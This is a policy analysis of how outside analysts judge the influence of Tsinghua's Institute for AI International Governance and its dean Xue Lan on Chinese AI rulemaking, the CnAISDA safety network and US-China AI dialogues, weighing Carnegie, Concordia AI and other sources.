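# How outside analysts judge the influence of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance

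## The institute, Chinese AI policymaking and the analysts who study them

The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) is a policy research body at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its researchers study how governments and international organizations regulate artificial intelligence, and its staff run conferences and take part in unofficial talks between Chinese and foreign experts. Its dean is Xue Lan, a public policy scholar who also advises the Chinese government. Outside analysts disagree about the institute's role. Some see its leaders as advisers who influence Chinese AI policy, some think it matters mainly in international talks, and some treat it as a voice of the party-state. Judging between these views requires knowing something about the institute, how Beijing writes its AI rules, and the fairly small group of people who have studied both.

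### The institute and its work

Tsinghua approved the institute in April 2020 as a "university-level research institution", according to I-AIIG's *Overview*. In the same document, the institute says it aims to raise Tsinghua's academic influence and policy leadership in the world and to provide "intellectual support for China's active engagement" in global AI governance. I-AIIG therefore presents supporting Chinese diplomacy as part of its work.

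Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs the academic committee. I-AIIG's *Academic Committee* lists the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Lab, a state-backed research center, among the members. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is honorary president, according to Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024). The paper surveys Chinese organizations that do similar work to foreign AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that study, test or coordinate work on the risks of advanced AI. The two vice deans under Xue are Liang Zheng and Xiao Qian. Xiao is also deputy director of another Tsinghua institute, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which Fu leads.

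I-AIIG researches policy. It does not build AI models, and Elmgren and Guest found no technical research there of the kind that the British and American safety institutes do. I-AIIG's *Research Focus* sets out three lines of work. The first is ethics and risk, including "extreme" risks from systems that people might fail to control, and where scientists should draw red lines. The second is international governance, which covers technical standards, open-source AI, help for countries with little AI capacity, and ways to measure whether governance works. The third is AI in industry, with self-driving vehicles as the main case.

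Catastrophic risk draws most of the foreign attention to the institute, but it is one of many topics studied there. The institute's researchers have also written on the European Union's AI Act and its lessons for China, on Chinese algorithm policy, and on the role of data in the rise of China's AI industry. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xue presented a draft index comparing the AI capacity of 92 countries, and Liang introduced a series of studies of how Chinese schools, banks, government offices and transport systems use AI, according to the institute's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). The United Nations University opened a hub for ethical and responsible AI at the institute in April 2026, according to *United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub* (2026).

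### Xue Lan's other posts

Xue holds so many positions that it is often hard to tell which one gives him the influence people attribute to him. The University of Hong Kong's *Professor Lan Xue*, a biography for a 2026 conference, has the fullest list. Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026), the Singapore AI conference SCAI's *Lan XUE* (2025) and the newsletter Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026) add posts or dates. The Org's *Xue Lan*, an entry on an org-chart website, adds a company directorship. These biographies rarely give starting dates, so for most posts the table gives only the date when a source listed him as holding the post.

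| Post | Date | Listed by |
|---|---|---|
| Associate dean, executive associate dean, then dean of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management | 2000–2018 (dean from 2008) | University of Hong Kong; SCAI |
| Dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua's international master's program | July 2026 | Fudan University |
| Director of the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy at Tsinghua | 2026 | University of Hong Kong |
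| Chair of the national AI governance expert committee | July 2026 | Fudan University |
| Counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet | 2026 | University of Hong Kong |
| Co-convener of the State Council degree committee's panel on public administration | 2026 | University of Hong Kong |
| Member of the National Committee for Strategic Consultation and Comprehensive Review | April 2025 | SCAI |
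| Member of the UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration | Summer 2026 | Pekingnology |
| Member of the OECD's advisory board on science, technology and innovation | July 2026 | Fudan University |
| Non-resident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution; adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon University | 2026 | University of Hong Kong |
| Independent non-executive director of Lenovo | Undated | The Org |

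Several of these posts would give Xue a hearing in government even if I-AIIG did not exist. One is chair of the expert committee, an advisory body that the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) set up. The committee published principles for AI governance in June 2019, ten months before Tsinghua approved the institute, and ethical norms in September 2021. Analysts often cite these documents when discussing Xue's influence, but they provide good evidence only about the committee and its chair, and very little about I-AIIG.

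The same caution applies to Tsinghua as a whole. CISS has run the best-known unofficial US-China talks on AI and security with Brookings since October 2019, with 14 rounds so far. People from I-AIIG take part, but the talks are older than I-AIIG. Yao's standing comes from his scientific work and from the other Tsinghua units he leads. Even at I-AIIG's own Shanghai forum in July 2026, it was Zhu Xufeng, the dean of the public policy school, who launched a new framework for the safety of AI agents.

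I-AIIG may plausibly matter because of this overlap, since well-connected people meet there and its staff write for them. To show that, an analyst would need more than a list of its dean's titles and would have to trace a piece of the institute's work into a committee text, a regulation or a negotiating position.

### How ideas become AI rules

The standard English-language account of how China makes AI rules is *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. It describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, a change in the world, such as the release of ChatGPT, creates a problem. Xi Jinping's priorities and Communist Party ideology then define the problem and rule out some solutions. Next, scholars, think tanks, companies and journalists debate solutions in what Sheehan calls the "world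 of ideas". Finally, party and state agencies turn some of the proposals into rules.

The order is loose, and proposals move back and forth between the layers. For AI, Sheehan found that most of the activity was in the expert debate and the bureaucracy. He saw no sign that Xi was managing the regulations personally, and he traced many provisions to Chinese academics and think tanks. For instance, after scholars and journalists documented the dangerous schedules that algorithms imposed on food delivery workers, regulators added worker protections to the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms. Companies can also influence the rules. Tencent popularized the bland term "deep synthesis" as a substitute for "deepfakes", and regulators adopted it.

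In these cases the last steps went through the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It brought its concerns to the party's Central Committee, wrote the draft once the committee approved the topic, and then recruited other ministries as co-signatories. While drafting, it often used experts from think tanks tied to MOST or to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which is the most obvious chance for an academic to influence policy.

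Sheehan placed I-AIIG in the world of ideas. His summary named it, alongside MIIT's think tank CAICT, as a notable institution that feeds into rulemaking, but the details he gave were more modest. CAICT's staff had worked closely with the CAC on AI governance projects, while I-AIIG had produced "sophisticated reports" that drew lessons from foreign algorithm rules and made recommendations for China. He did not link any clause of a regulation to those reports. He listed Xue and Liang separately, as individual scholars.

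Parts of this picture are out of date. In 2023 the State Council had just announced work on a comprehensive AI law, and Sheehan thought a draft might appear that year or the next. By the summer of 2026, in a speech translated by Pekingnology, Xue was describing a more piecemeal approach, with a revised Cybersecurity Law that covers AI and separate rules on deep synthesis and generative AI. He mentioned no general AI law, and neither did Sheehan in his guide to the bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026).

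In the newer guide, Sheehan still describes the CAC as the lead author and enforcer of binding rules. For years it focused mostly on political content, but over the past two years or so it has also addressed other dangers, and in 2025 two bodies under it published a risk framework that devotes significant space to loss of human control. MIIT handles industrial uses of AI, co-signs the CAC's rules and supplies much of the technical work behind them. The State Council issues the large development plans, such as the 2017 AI plan and the 2025 "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy.

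The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, is a newcomer that Sheehan did not count among the main players in 2023. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Beijing never announced this role, and Sheehan does not know quite how it works, but the NDRC has been the second signatory on key regulations since mid-2023. The foreign ministry now has a Coordinator for AI Affairs, the title Sun Xiaobo held when he delivered his *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (2026).

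Party commissions sit above all these agencies, and Sheehan argues that the real political power lies with the party. The CAC also serves as the office of the party's cyberspace commission, whose chair is Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi. In 2023 the party revived a Central Science and Technology Commission and made MOST its office. Since then MOST has concentrated on strategy, research funding and advice to the top leadership, and has been less involved in domestic regulation.

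This last change probably matters most for Xue. His expert committee is tied to MOST, so his most visible official channel now leads to the people who set the general direction of science policy rather than those who write the rules. It is unclear how much advice passes through that channel. Sheehan warns that bureaucratic politics in Beijing are very hard to read from outside and that parts of his guide are informed speculation.

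### Who the assessors are

Three organizations supply most of the close English-language analysis of I-AIIG and the people around it. The first is Carnegie. In 2023, Sheehan used a method he calls reverse engineering, starting with finished regulations and tracing their terms and provisions back through state media, academic debate and the agencies. His colleague Scott Singer, with Elmgren and Guest, studied the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). Chinese institutions launched this network in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. The study drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. Interviews can reveal unpublished maneuvering, but people who took part in a policy fight have some reason to describe their own role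 favorably.

Elmgren and Guest's 2024 survey, published by the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, rests on open sources. They read a fixed set of English-language publications, ran Mandarin searches on Google and the Chinese engine Sogou, and searched Chinese government websites for the same terms. Readers can check nearly all of this material, but open sources record conferences, papers and speeches much better than they record influence. Elmgren and Guest also included an academic group only if it had unusually close connections to policymaking, so I-AIIG's presence in the survey already reflects a judgment about its connections. The support for that judgment is thin in places. Elmgren and Guest call Xue and Fu "well-connected to Chinese policymakers", but the source they give at that point is an article in *Science* on extreme AI risks that Xue co-authored, which shows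 his concerns about AI but doesn't show that policymakers listen to him.

Concordia AI is a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and publishes a widely used newsletter and reports on the subject in China. It participates in the events it reports on, though foreign readers sometimes take it for an outside observer. Elmgren and Guest cite its article "Concordia AI at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2023" for the session on frontier AI safety at I-AIIG's 2023 forum. Taking part gives Concordia AI knowledge that outsiders lack, but also a stake in the event having mattered.

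These sources draw heavily on one another. Elmgren and Guest wrote the 2024 survey and are two of the 2025 Carnegie paper's three authors. Their English-language reading for the survey consisted of Concordia's publications, Sheehan's Carnegie series and a book chapter by the legal scholar Angela Zhang, and both Sheehan and Singer gave feedback on the survey. Singer and colleagues cite the survey in their profile of Xue and I-AIIG, and they thank Sheehan for comments on their drafts. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, a California research group that works on the dangers of superintelligence, cites the 2025 paper.

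Few people work on the subject in English, so it makes sense for them to read each other's work. But a remark in a Concordia newsletter could be repeated in the survey, then in the Carnegie paper and then in a MIRI report, making one remark look like four findings. Agreement among these analysts is most useful as evidence when one of them adds something new, such as an interview or a Chinese document that the others had not used.

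## The view that its leaders shape Chinese AI policy

Singer and colleagues make the strongest case that people at I-AIIG influence Chinese policy. They describe Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Andrew Yao as policy entrepreneurs, meaning people in or out of government who use their effort and connections to get an idea adopted as policy. All three hold posts at I-AIIG, though Fu and Yao do most of their work elsewhere at Tsinghua. The three have promoted the idea that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or because people lose control of it.

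The argument is roughly that Chinese leaders rely on academics for technical advice and for news of foreign debates. On this account, these three took up a worry that was spreading among scientists in China and abroad, and they helped win government support for a Chinese counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes. Two months after the Chinese institute's launch, Xi Jinping spoke about AI risks in stronger terms than before. But Singer and colleagues call the safety-minded group a minority in Chinese AI policy, and in June 2025 they considered it an open question whether the group could change domestic rules.

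There is good evidence that the institute's leaders have access to top officials. Xue has lectured three times at study sessions of the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, most recently in 2019 on emergency management, according to an anonymous article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Fu is a former vice minister. Xi sent Yao a public letter of praise in 2024, the same year Yao told a Shanghai audience that if humanity did nothing, it would "be eliminated" by AI. But the letter praised Yao's scientific work, so it gives little indication of whether Xi shares his fears.

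### The expert committee's ethical norms

The ethical norms that Xue's expert committee issued in 2021 contain six basic requirements and 18 specific ones. Analysts most often cite the instruction to "ensure that AI is always under human control", as translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). CSET noted that the committee gave no means of enforcement and no penalties. But Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank MERICS told the South China Morning Post that the norms were the government's first real specification on AI ethics, after some high-level principles.

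Sheehan said in 2026 that wording from MOST's expert committees survives in later documents such as the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of China's position on international AI rules from October 2023. In its 2019 principles, the committee wanted AI to become auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2019). The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the same four qualities and also demands that AI always remain under human control. The overlap is even clearer in the Chinese originals, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019) and *全球人工智能治理倡议*, where the four terms are identical and in the same order. Both originals also contain the same phrase making the common well-being of humanity the goal of AI development.

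This is probably the best evidence that something Xue's committee wrote made it into a major state document. But some of the committee's language came from the leadership. The Politburo had already called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI in October 2018, a few months before MOST set up the committee, and the committee then used the phrase in its principles. When that phrase appears in a later document, the drafters could have taken it from either source. The four-part formula is more distinctive, so they are more likely to have taken that from the committee. It is also unclear which sentences Xue wrote himself. The Initiative is a diplomatic statement and doesn't bind any Chinese company.

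Ethics reviews illustrate MOST's retreat from domestic regulation, which has weakened the committee's route to regulators. MOST led the early push to make the reviews mandatory for research in sensitive fields, including AI, but Sheehan writes that MIIT took the lead when officials wrote the final regulation in 2025. Yao Yian's *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a pilot guideline on AI ethics review that MIIT issued with nine other departments.

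It is unclear whether the committee is still active. Fudan University and Pekingnology both listed Xue as its chair in 2026, but Singer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that he "was" the chair. Xue could also hold the title even if the committee no longer met or advised anyone, and these analysts discuss none of its publications after the 2021 norms.

### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

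The creation of CnAISDA is the clearest success the three can claim. In November 2023, Britain hosted a summit on AI risk at Bletchley Park, where it and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes. China sent a vice minister of science and technology and signed the summit's declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable AI could do catastrophic harm. According to Singer and colleagues, the new institutes gave worried Chinese experts a model to follow. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panelists were enthusiastic about China having its own institute. A month later, the party leadership called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", without saying which risks it had in mind.

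China also had a diplomatic incentive to create an AI safety institute. The United States was planning the first meeting of an international network of such institutes for November 2024, and Sheehan reports that foreign contacts told China it would need one even to be considered for an invitation. Some leading Chinese AI experts then began pressing the government to create an institute, and parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. Meanwhile, groups in Beijing and Shanghai launched institutes with similar names. The debate was still going on when the network met in San Francisco. China was not a member at the time, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).

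CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at an event on the sidelines of the Paris AI Action Summit. I-AIIG hosted the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao leads. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), Xue introduced the new body. Fu promoted it at another event in Paris and in a newspaper article.

The government had chosen a network of eight existing organizations over a new agency, so it did not have to pick a winner among the competing groups. Members include Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and MIIT's think tank CAICT. Singer and colleagues call Tsinghua the network's "nucleus" because CnAISDA's address and phone number are both there, and because Tsinghua is well represented among its experts, especially those who have warned publicly about catastrophic risk. However, several parts of Tsinghua are involved, including Yao's computer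 science institute. I-AIIG itself can be credited only with co-hosting the launch and later events, and with its dean's statements on the network's behalf.

CnAISDA's tie to the government has become clearer since June 2025, when Singer and colleagues could say only that the NDRC, the economic planning agency, might be the sponsor. In July, Huo Fupeng, who directs a center at the NDRC, said publicly that the founders had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes this as the first confirmation by an official. Sheehan has since written that he and others were told that CnAISDA sits under the NDRC, though it is not formally part of the government. If so, CnAISDA links Xue and his colleagues to an agency that co-signs important AI regulations, which could matter more than his committee's link to MOST. But Sheehan's account rests on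 private conversations, and nobody has shown that advice reaches the NDRC through CnAISDA.

CnAISDA also has very few resources of its own. In 2025, Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA, and its website existed only in English. The British institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and now has more than 100 full-time staff. Several CnAISDA members test AI models, but the association itself had no testing role. In 2026, Sheehan still found it unclear whether it had any power beyond that of its members.

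Well-connected experts may have persuaded the state that advanced AI is dangerous, or officials may have wanted a seat at international meetings and approved the most limited body that might qualify for one. Singer and colleagues think the wish to take part in global discussions was probably the main reason for the government's support. The experts may still deserve credit, since policy entrepreneurs often succeed by offering officials something they already want. But the body has no budget and no power to test models, which fits the second explanation better.

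### The April 2025 Politburo session

On April 25, 2025, the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first since 2018. Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to the official summary translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Singer and colleagues inferred that the people behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership's thinking. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, a collection of short expert comments, Singer wrote more confidently that CnAISDA was "gaining meaningful influence".

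One objection is that the expert who briefed the Politburo, Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, had no known role at I-AIIG. Three months after the briefing, he warned a Shanghai audience that AI systems in charge of their own training could develop beyond human control. Concordia AI noted that he had not previously spoken in public about such risks. It is quite possible that he told the Politburo about them without help from Xue or Yao.

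However, the choice of lecturer may not tell us much. According to ChinaTalk, party staff choose someone who will say what the leader expects, and then take the lecturer through as many as three rehearsals. One earlier lecturer said that preparation took more than three months. If Xi's staff had largely settled the message beforehand, Zheng may not have been its source either. CnAISDA is also less likely to have been the source, since the session took place only ten weeks after the Paris launch and planning may well have started before the association existed. Xue and Yao could still have had influence through older contacts.

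The only known link between I-AIIG and a Politburo lecture on AI is Gao Wen, who sits on the institute's academic committee. He gave the earlier lecture, in 2018, about a year and a half before Tsinghua approved I-AIIG.

Comparing wording is another way to test this view. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI pointed out in the DigiChina collection that similar mechanisms appeared in the 2021 ethical norms and in the National Emergency Response Plan, which the government revised in February 2025. AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) contains the full text of the norms.

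| Date | Document | Relevant provisions | Text or description from |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Expert committee's ethical norms | Risk monitoring, an early warning mechanism and, in a separate article, emergency mechanisms | AGORA |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA launch document | Early warning thresholds for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks | Singer and colleagues |
| February 2025 | National Emergency Response Plan | AI safety as a risk to monitor, alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies | Concordia AI |
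| April 2025 | Summary of the Politburo session | Systems for technology monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response | CSET |

Xi's three measures are closer to the 2021 norms than to the CnAISDA document, and the summary of his speech does not mention catastrophic or existential risk. Xue may have influenced the measures, since he chaired the committee that wrote the norms and had lectured the Politburo on emergency management. But monitoring, warning and response are also standard terms in disaster planning. By April the leadership had already placed AI among the hazards the state should watch, so Xi's staff could have written this passage without consulting anyone at Tsinghua.

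Xi also called AI a potential public good, which Singer considered a direct borrowing from a 2024 statement by Chinese and foreign scientists. Xue was one of those scientists and had earlier been the lead author of a report that described AI safety as a global public good. ChinaTalk's author found it plausible that the phrase had influenced Xi, but noted two differences. Xi was talking about the benefits of AI, whereas Xue's report was about the benefits of making it safe. Xi also said "international" public good, which state media mistranslated into English as "global". Singer quoted that translation, which made the match look closer than it was in Chinese.

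More recently, Xue has used Xi's term. *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026), written for the theory page of the party newspaper *People's Daily*, begins with the opening ceremony of that year's World AI Conference, where Xi gave the main speech. Whatever happened in 2025, Xue seems to be adopting Xi's vocabulary here.

Other contributors to the DigiChina collection saw less change in the Politburo session. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how consistent the summary was with earlier party messages, and noted that it did not mention large language models or artificial general intelligence. Wagner and Zhou thought Xi had amplified existing policy without redirecting it. On balance, the session shows that concern about AI risk had reached the party's top leaders, but it is weak evidence about who brought it to their attention.

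### The Shanghai test and the rules since

Singer and colleagues named the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 as an early test of their view. They would look at how seriously top leaders engaged with the risks of advanced AI and whether concrete commitments followed.

The results were mixed. Premier Li Qiang said in his opening speech that humans should always control AI, but Concordia AI, whose staff attended, found his main messages very similar to the previous year's. The conference released an action plan that proposed shared safety testing and emergency response, but the central government did not issue it directly, and no agency was publicly responsible for carrying it out.

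CnAISDA did gain a prominent platform. Xue and Yao both took part in its three-hour plenary, the first at the conference to focus explicitly on safety. The most specific result was an updated set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese AI companies. It includes a pledge to join international safety discussions and a broader promise to prevent "frontier" risks, which it does not define. Accounts differ on who signed. Concordia AI counted five new companies on top of the original 17, which included DeepSeek, while a later Carnegie publication says DeepSeek was absent from the second round.

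*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers in October 2025, was noticeably more cautious than the assessment Singer, Elmgren and Guest had made in June. They still thought that CnAISDA could become important, and they were encouraged by the risk testing at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But they wrote that the association had so far taken "little substantive action" on potentially global-scale risks. The party had called for a supervision system in 2024, and they described the result as "more of an engagement platform". They added that none of the Chinese companies that had signed an earlier set of international safety commitments had fulfilled them. They did not repeat their inference about the Politburo.

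CnAISDA has stayed active since then, mainly in research and dialogue. In July 2026, it held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai, co-hosted by I-AIIG, with more than 70 participants. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026) says the association will work on safety evaluation, standards and international exchange, but does not mention any role in writing or enforcing rules.

The leadership's language has not changed much either. At the 2026 conference, Xi again promised better laws and ethical guidelines to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on that conference was still waiting to see whether such signals would lead to more safety research or tighter regulation.

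Neither Sheehan nor the Carnegie authors have tied a clause in a binding rule to I-AIIG or CnAISDA. Private advice could have had an effect that they cannot see, but the closest public example is a technical guideline on AI ethics and safety, issued in May 2026 by the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC. The drafters wanted humans to keep the leading role over AI, with ways to intervene at key stages, much as Xue's committee had in 2021. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) notes that the guideline creates no new rules. Jiang and Shi (2026), in *Guideline calls for human-centric AI*, list Tsinghua among the drafters, alongside Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, but do not say which part of the university was involved.

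## The view that its weight lies in international dialogue

Some analysts care more about whom foreigners should talk to in China than about who shapes Chinese rules. I-AIIG does fairly well by that standard, because its staff regularly bring Chinese and foreign experts together. There is much less evidence that governments act on these discussions.

### The 2024 survey of counterparts

When Elmgren and Guest published *Chinese AISI Counterparts* in October 2024, China had no national AI safety institute, and foreign institutes needed to know whom to approach instead. The survey uses three core functions from earlier research on the American, British and Japanese institutes: technical research (including tests of AI models), standards, and cooperation at home and abroad. In their Mandarin searches, Elmgren and Guest paired "AI safety" with words for testing, standards, international cooperation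 or diplomacy, then ran further searches on each organization they found.

To qualify, an organization had to perform at least one of the functions. If that work made up less than half of its activity, Elmgren and Guest wanted more than one sign of it, such as several publications. An institute could therefore meet this requirement with an annual conference and a few related events, even if they had no effect. Elmgren and Guest also required close links to the government, partly because they thought such links made an organization more likely to influence policy.

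Elmgren and Guest picked out five organizations as the most promising counterparts:

| Organization | Functions it performs | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT, MIIT's think tank | Technical research, standards, international cooperation | Testing AI models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Technical research, standards, international cooperation | Technical research, testing and international cooperation |
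| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Technical research, standards, international cooperation | International cooperation |
| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Standards | Standards |
| I-AIIG | International cooperation | International cooperation |

I-AIIG has a single function because, unlike the other bodies, it does no technical work. CAICT had a safety benchmark of 400,000 questions and used part of it to test eight language models in early 2024. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had published a benchmark that covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and TC260 had written a voluntary risk framework that includes loss of human control. A foreign safety institute that wanted to compare test results would have had little to discuss with I-AIIG.

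Even in international cooperation, I-AIIG had a strong competitor in BAAI, which develops large AI models with state funding. BAAI's last two annual conferences had included sessions on AI safety with foreign speakers such as Stuart Russell. Visitors to BAAI could therefore meet engineers as well as attend a conference.

The list also doesn't rank institutions by power. Elmgren and Guest advised against approaching the CAC because of its central role in censorship, although they thought it the body most likely to stop the release of a dangerous model. They were also wary of the military links of Peng Cheng Lab, whose director sits on I-AIIG's academic committee. I-AIIG may be on the list partly because dealing with it is less politically risky for Western governments.

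### Sheehan's advice to American officials

Sheehan wrote his 2026 guide after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that May to start an official dialogue on AI. He suggested a Chinese agency for each possible subject: the CAC for testing and standards, the NDRC for AI policy as a whole, MOST for the long-term direction of the science, MIIT for industrial uses, and the foreign ministry for multilateral governance. He thought Vice Premier He Lifeng, a former head of the NDRC, was the most logical counterpart for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who seemed to be leading for the United States.

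Sheehan never mentions I-AIIG and names Xue Lan only once, in a footnote on CnAISDA. He warns that the people best placed to engage with Americans often have no real power in the Chinese system, while those with power often lack the experience or the wish to deal with foreigners. His examples are government bodies such as the CAC, which has a direct line to one of Xi's closest aides but, as far as Sheehan knows, little experience of discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials. But the first half of his warning also describes I-AIIG quite well, since its leaders have long experience abroad and the institute has no authority over policy.

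The omission is weak evidence that the institute is unimportant, because Sheehan was writing about talks between governments. A university institute can't commit China to anything, so nobody would expect it on the delegation. At the previous official dialogue, in May 2024, the foreign ministry led a Chinese team from MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. As far as Sheehan knows, the American team came only from the National Security Council and the State and Commerce Departments, so American think tanks such as Brookings would look unimportant by this measure too.

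The footnote is also more favorable to Xue than its position suggests. Sheehan writes that some of CnAISDA's members and people "play quite significant roles in AI testing and policy", and gives Xue and Andrew Yao as examples of the people. However, the same sentence covers CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which do the testing, and Sheehan doesn't explain what Xue's role in policy is.

Xue could also be useful to Americans without attending official talks. Sheehan recommends MOST as a channel for telling China's leaders where AI may be heading, and a foreign scientist who persuaded Xue that some risk was serious might reach the ministry through his expert committee. But Sheehan gives no example of anyone using this route.

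### Where Concordia AI places the institute's people

Parts of Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* reports have little bearing on a policy institute. For the 2024 edition, Concordia AI tracked technical research by collecting papers on frontier AI safety that Chinese authors had published between April 2023 and May 2024, so I-AIIG's studies of foreign regulation would not count. A new edition followed in July 2026.

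Concordia AI's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) discusses China's "policy community" separately from a set of expert views, and includes people from the institute in both. It places Fu Ying, I-AIIG's honorary president, in the policy community, citing her call for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. It places Xiao Qian, an I-AIIG vice dean, among the experts, whose views it describes as influencing domestic debate without representing government policy. The newsletter identifies Fu as a former vice minister and Xiao as deputy director of CISS, and mentions neither I-AIIG nor Xue.

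The two headings don't show much. The policy community also includes a scholar from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, so Fu's place there doesn't mean that she speaks for the government or that it listens to her. The titles are more informative. When Concordia AI wanted Tsinghua's views on relations with the United States, it went to people at CISS, quoting a second CISS scholar, Sun Chenghao, at similar length.

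According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, Xue took part in its safety forum at the World AI Conference in July 2026, along with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the UN technology official Amandeep Singh Gill. They discussed open models, self-improving AI systems, and global governance. Xue evidently has the standing to share a platform with leading foreign experts, but Concordia AI chose the speakers, so his place on the panel is little evidence of his influence in Beijing.

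### The forums and unofficial talks

I-AIIG's main international event is its yearly International Forum on AI Cooperation and Governance. In 2023 the speakers included Bengio and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. In a session on frontier AI, Chinese experts and people from Anthropic and the nonprofit The Future Society discussed what scientists and developers could do about safety. Elmgren and Guest report that in July 2024 the institute also held a forum on frontier AI in Shanghai and a closed-door meeting for Chinese and American academics, executives and think tank researchers.

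These events are good evidence that prominent foreigners accept I-AIIG's invitations. Elmgren and Guest call its role in international dialogue "significant", but they support this with a list of meetings and name no agreement, company policy or government decision that resulted from one. The United Nations University hub that opened at the institute in 2026 gives I-AIIG a more permanent foreign connection, but it is to the UN's academic arm rather than to the diplomats who negotiate UN texts.

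The International Dialogues on AI Safety have produced more concrete results. Scientists mainly from China and Western countries meet and agree on joint statements about the dangers of advanced AI, and they had issued three by October 2024. Both Chinese conveners, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, sit on I-AIIG's academic committee, and Elmgren and Guest cite the statement from the Beijing meeting as an example of Xue's concern about severe risks. But they describe BAAI as a co-host of that meeting and closely involved in the series, and they do not list it among I-AIIG's activities. Officials could at least borrow from the statements. The best-known possible example is Xi's description of AI as a public good, but it only weakly resembles them.

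Fu and Xiao have also taken part in the unofficial (Track II) talks between CISS and Brookings. Participants have discussed principles for AI-enabled weapons and the use of AI in nuclear weapons control. They also wrote a shared glossary of AI terms and picked out topics the two governments might take up.

Later in 2024, after the first government dialogue, China and the United States officially agreed on one of those topics, the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. The experts' earlier talks on the issue may have made agreement easier. But both governments had obvious reasons to want it anyway, and the similarity in topic is not enough to show that the idea came from the talks. If the unofficial talks did help, most of the credit would belong to CISS and Brookings.

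People who take part in unofficial talks tend to expect more from official ones. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports a survey in which specialists in US-China relations and participants in Track II talks rated possible topics for a government dialogue by their value and by the chance of progress. Both groups generally thought cooperation would be valuable. The specialists gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic on nearly every issue. Its members may know better what the other side would accept, but they may also have been more hopeful before they joined the talks, or have come to share their counterparts' outlook.

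### The official talks of 2026

The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in May began through the trade negotiations. On September 20, He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York for economic talks that also covered AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Days later, the White House announced a separate "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

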